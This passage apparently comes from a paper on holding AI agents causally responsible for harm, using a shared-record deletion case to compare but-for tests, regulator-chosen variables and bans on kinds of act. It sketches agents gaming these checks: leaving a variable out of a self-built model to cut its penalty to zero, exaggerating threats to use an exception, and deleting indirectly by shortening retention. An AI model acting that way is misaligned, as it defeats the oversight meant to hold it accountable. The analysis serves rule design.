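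An agent that builds its own model while planning is the worst candidate to choose the variables, because it can reduce its expected penalty to 0 by leaving one out. Its developer knows the system well but has an interest in the result. A regulator has less interest in clearing the agent but may not know how the system chooses between requests. The developer could disclose that mechanism and the regulator could choose the variables, with a duty to update them when the mechanism changes. None of the work on causal models tests such an arrangement.

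Even a careful specification covers only the routes that somebody thought of. If it lists deletion requests, for example, it has no variable for a process that encrypts the record and discards the key.

### Forbidding kinds of act

A third response is to avoid the question of causation. The rule could forbid the agent to request the deletion of a shared record without its owners' consent, whatever any other process was about to do. The agent breaks this rule in all three versions as soon as A is 1. Nobody has to model the clean-up process or predict what would otherwise happen, and the agent can check the rule before acting.

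The closest support for a ban comes from Richens and colleagues, who say that shooting someone is arguably harmful in itself, whatever anyone else would have done. But they are discussing a case where Alice's shot spares Bob from torture, and they think the shot's direct harm is not the morally relevant harm in that case. Their example therefore supports assessing an act apart from its backups, but not forbidding it regardless of its consequences. The case for a ban is an inference from the failures in the table.

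A ban on a kind of act could also help the causal tests. The normality condition needs a norm that we can apply before we know what caused what, and "do not delete shared records without consent" is such a norm. Under this norm, a situation in which the agent files no request is more normal than what actually happened, which counts in favour of calling the request a cause.

Like the combined rule, a ban can be too strict. It forbids deleting a record that has exposed everyone's passwords, even when the deletion is urgent and the owners are asleep. If the ban covers parts of records, it also forbids removing the damaged field. An exception for deletions that prevent a greater loss would solve both problems, but the agent would again have to work out what would happen without the deletion. The exception is still safer than the plain but-for test, because a backup that would have done *equal*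 damage doesn't justify the deletion. An agent that exaggerates the threat could still misuse it.

A ban can also be too narrow, because a different kind of act may cause the same harm. Suppose the agent makes no deletion request but shortens how long the system keeps old records, and the clean-up process then deletes this one. The agent has not broken the ban. If nothing else would have deleted the record, the new setting is an ordinary but-for cause of the loss, so a but-for rule would catch it. Using both rules covers direct deletions even when there is a backup cause, and indirect deletions when there is none. It still misses an agent that shortens the period for a record that another process was already about to delete.
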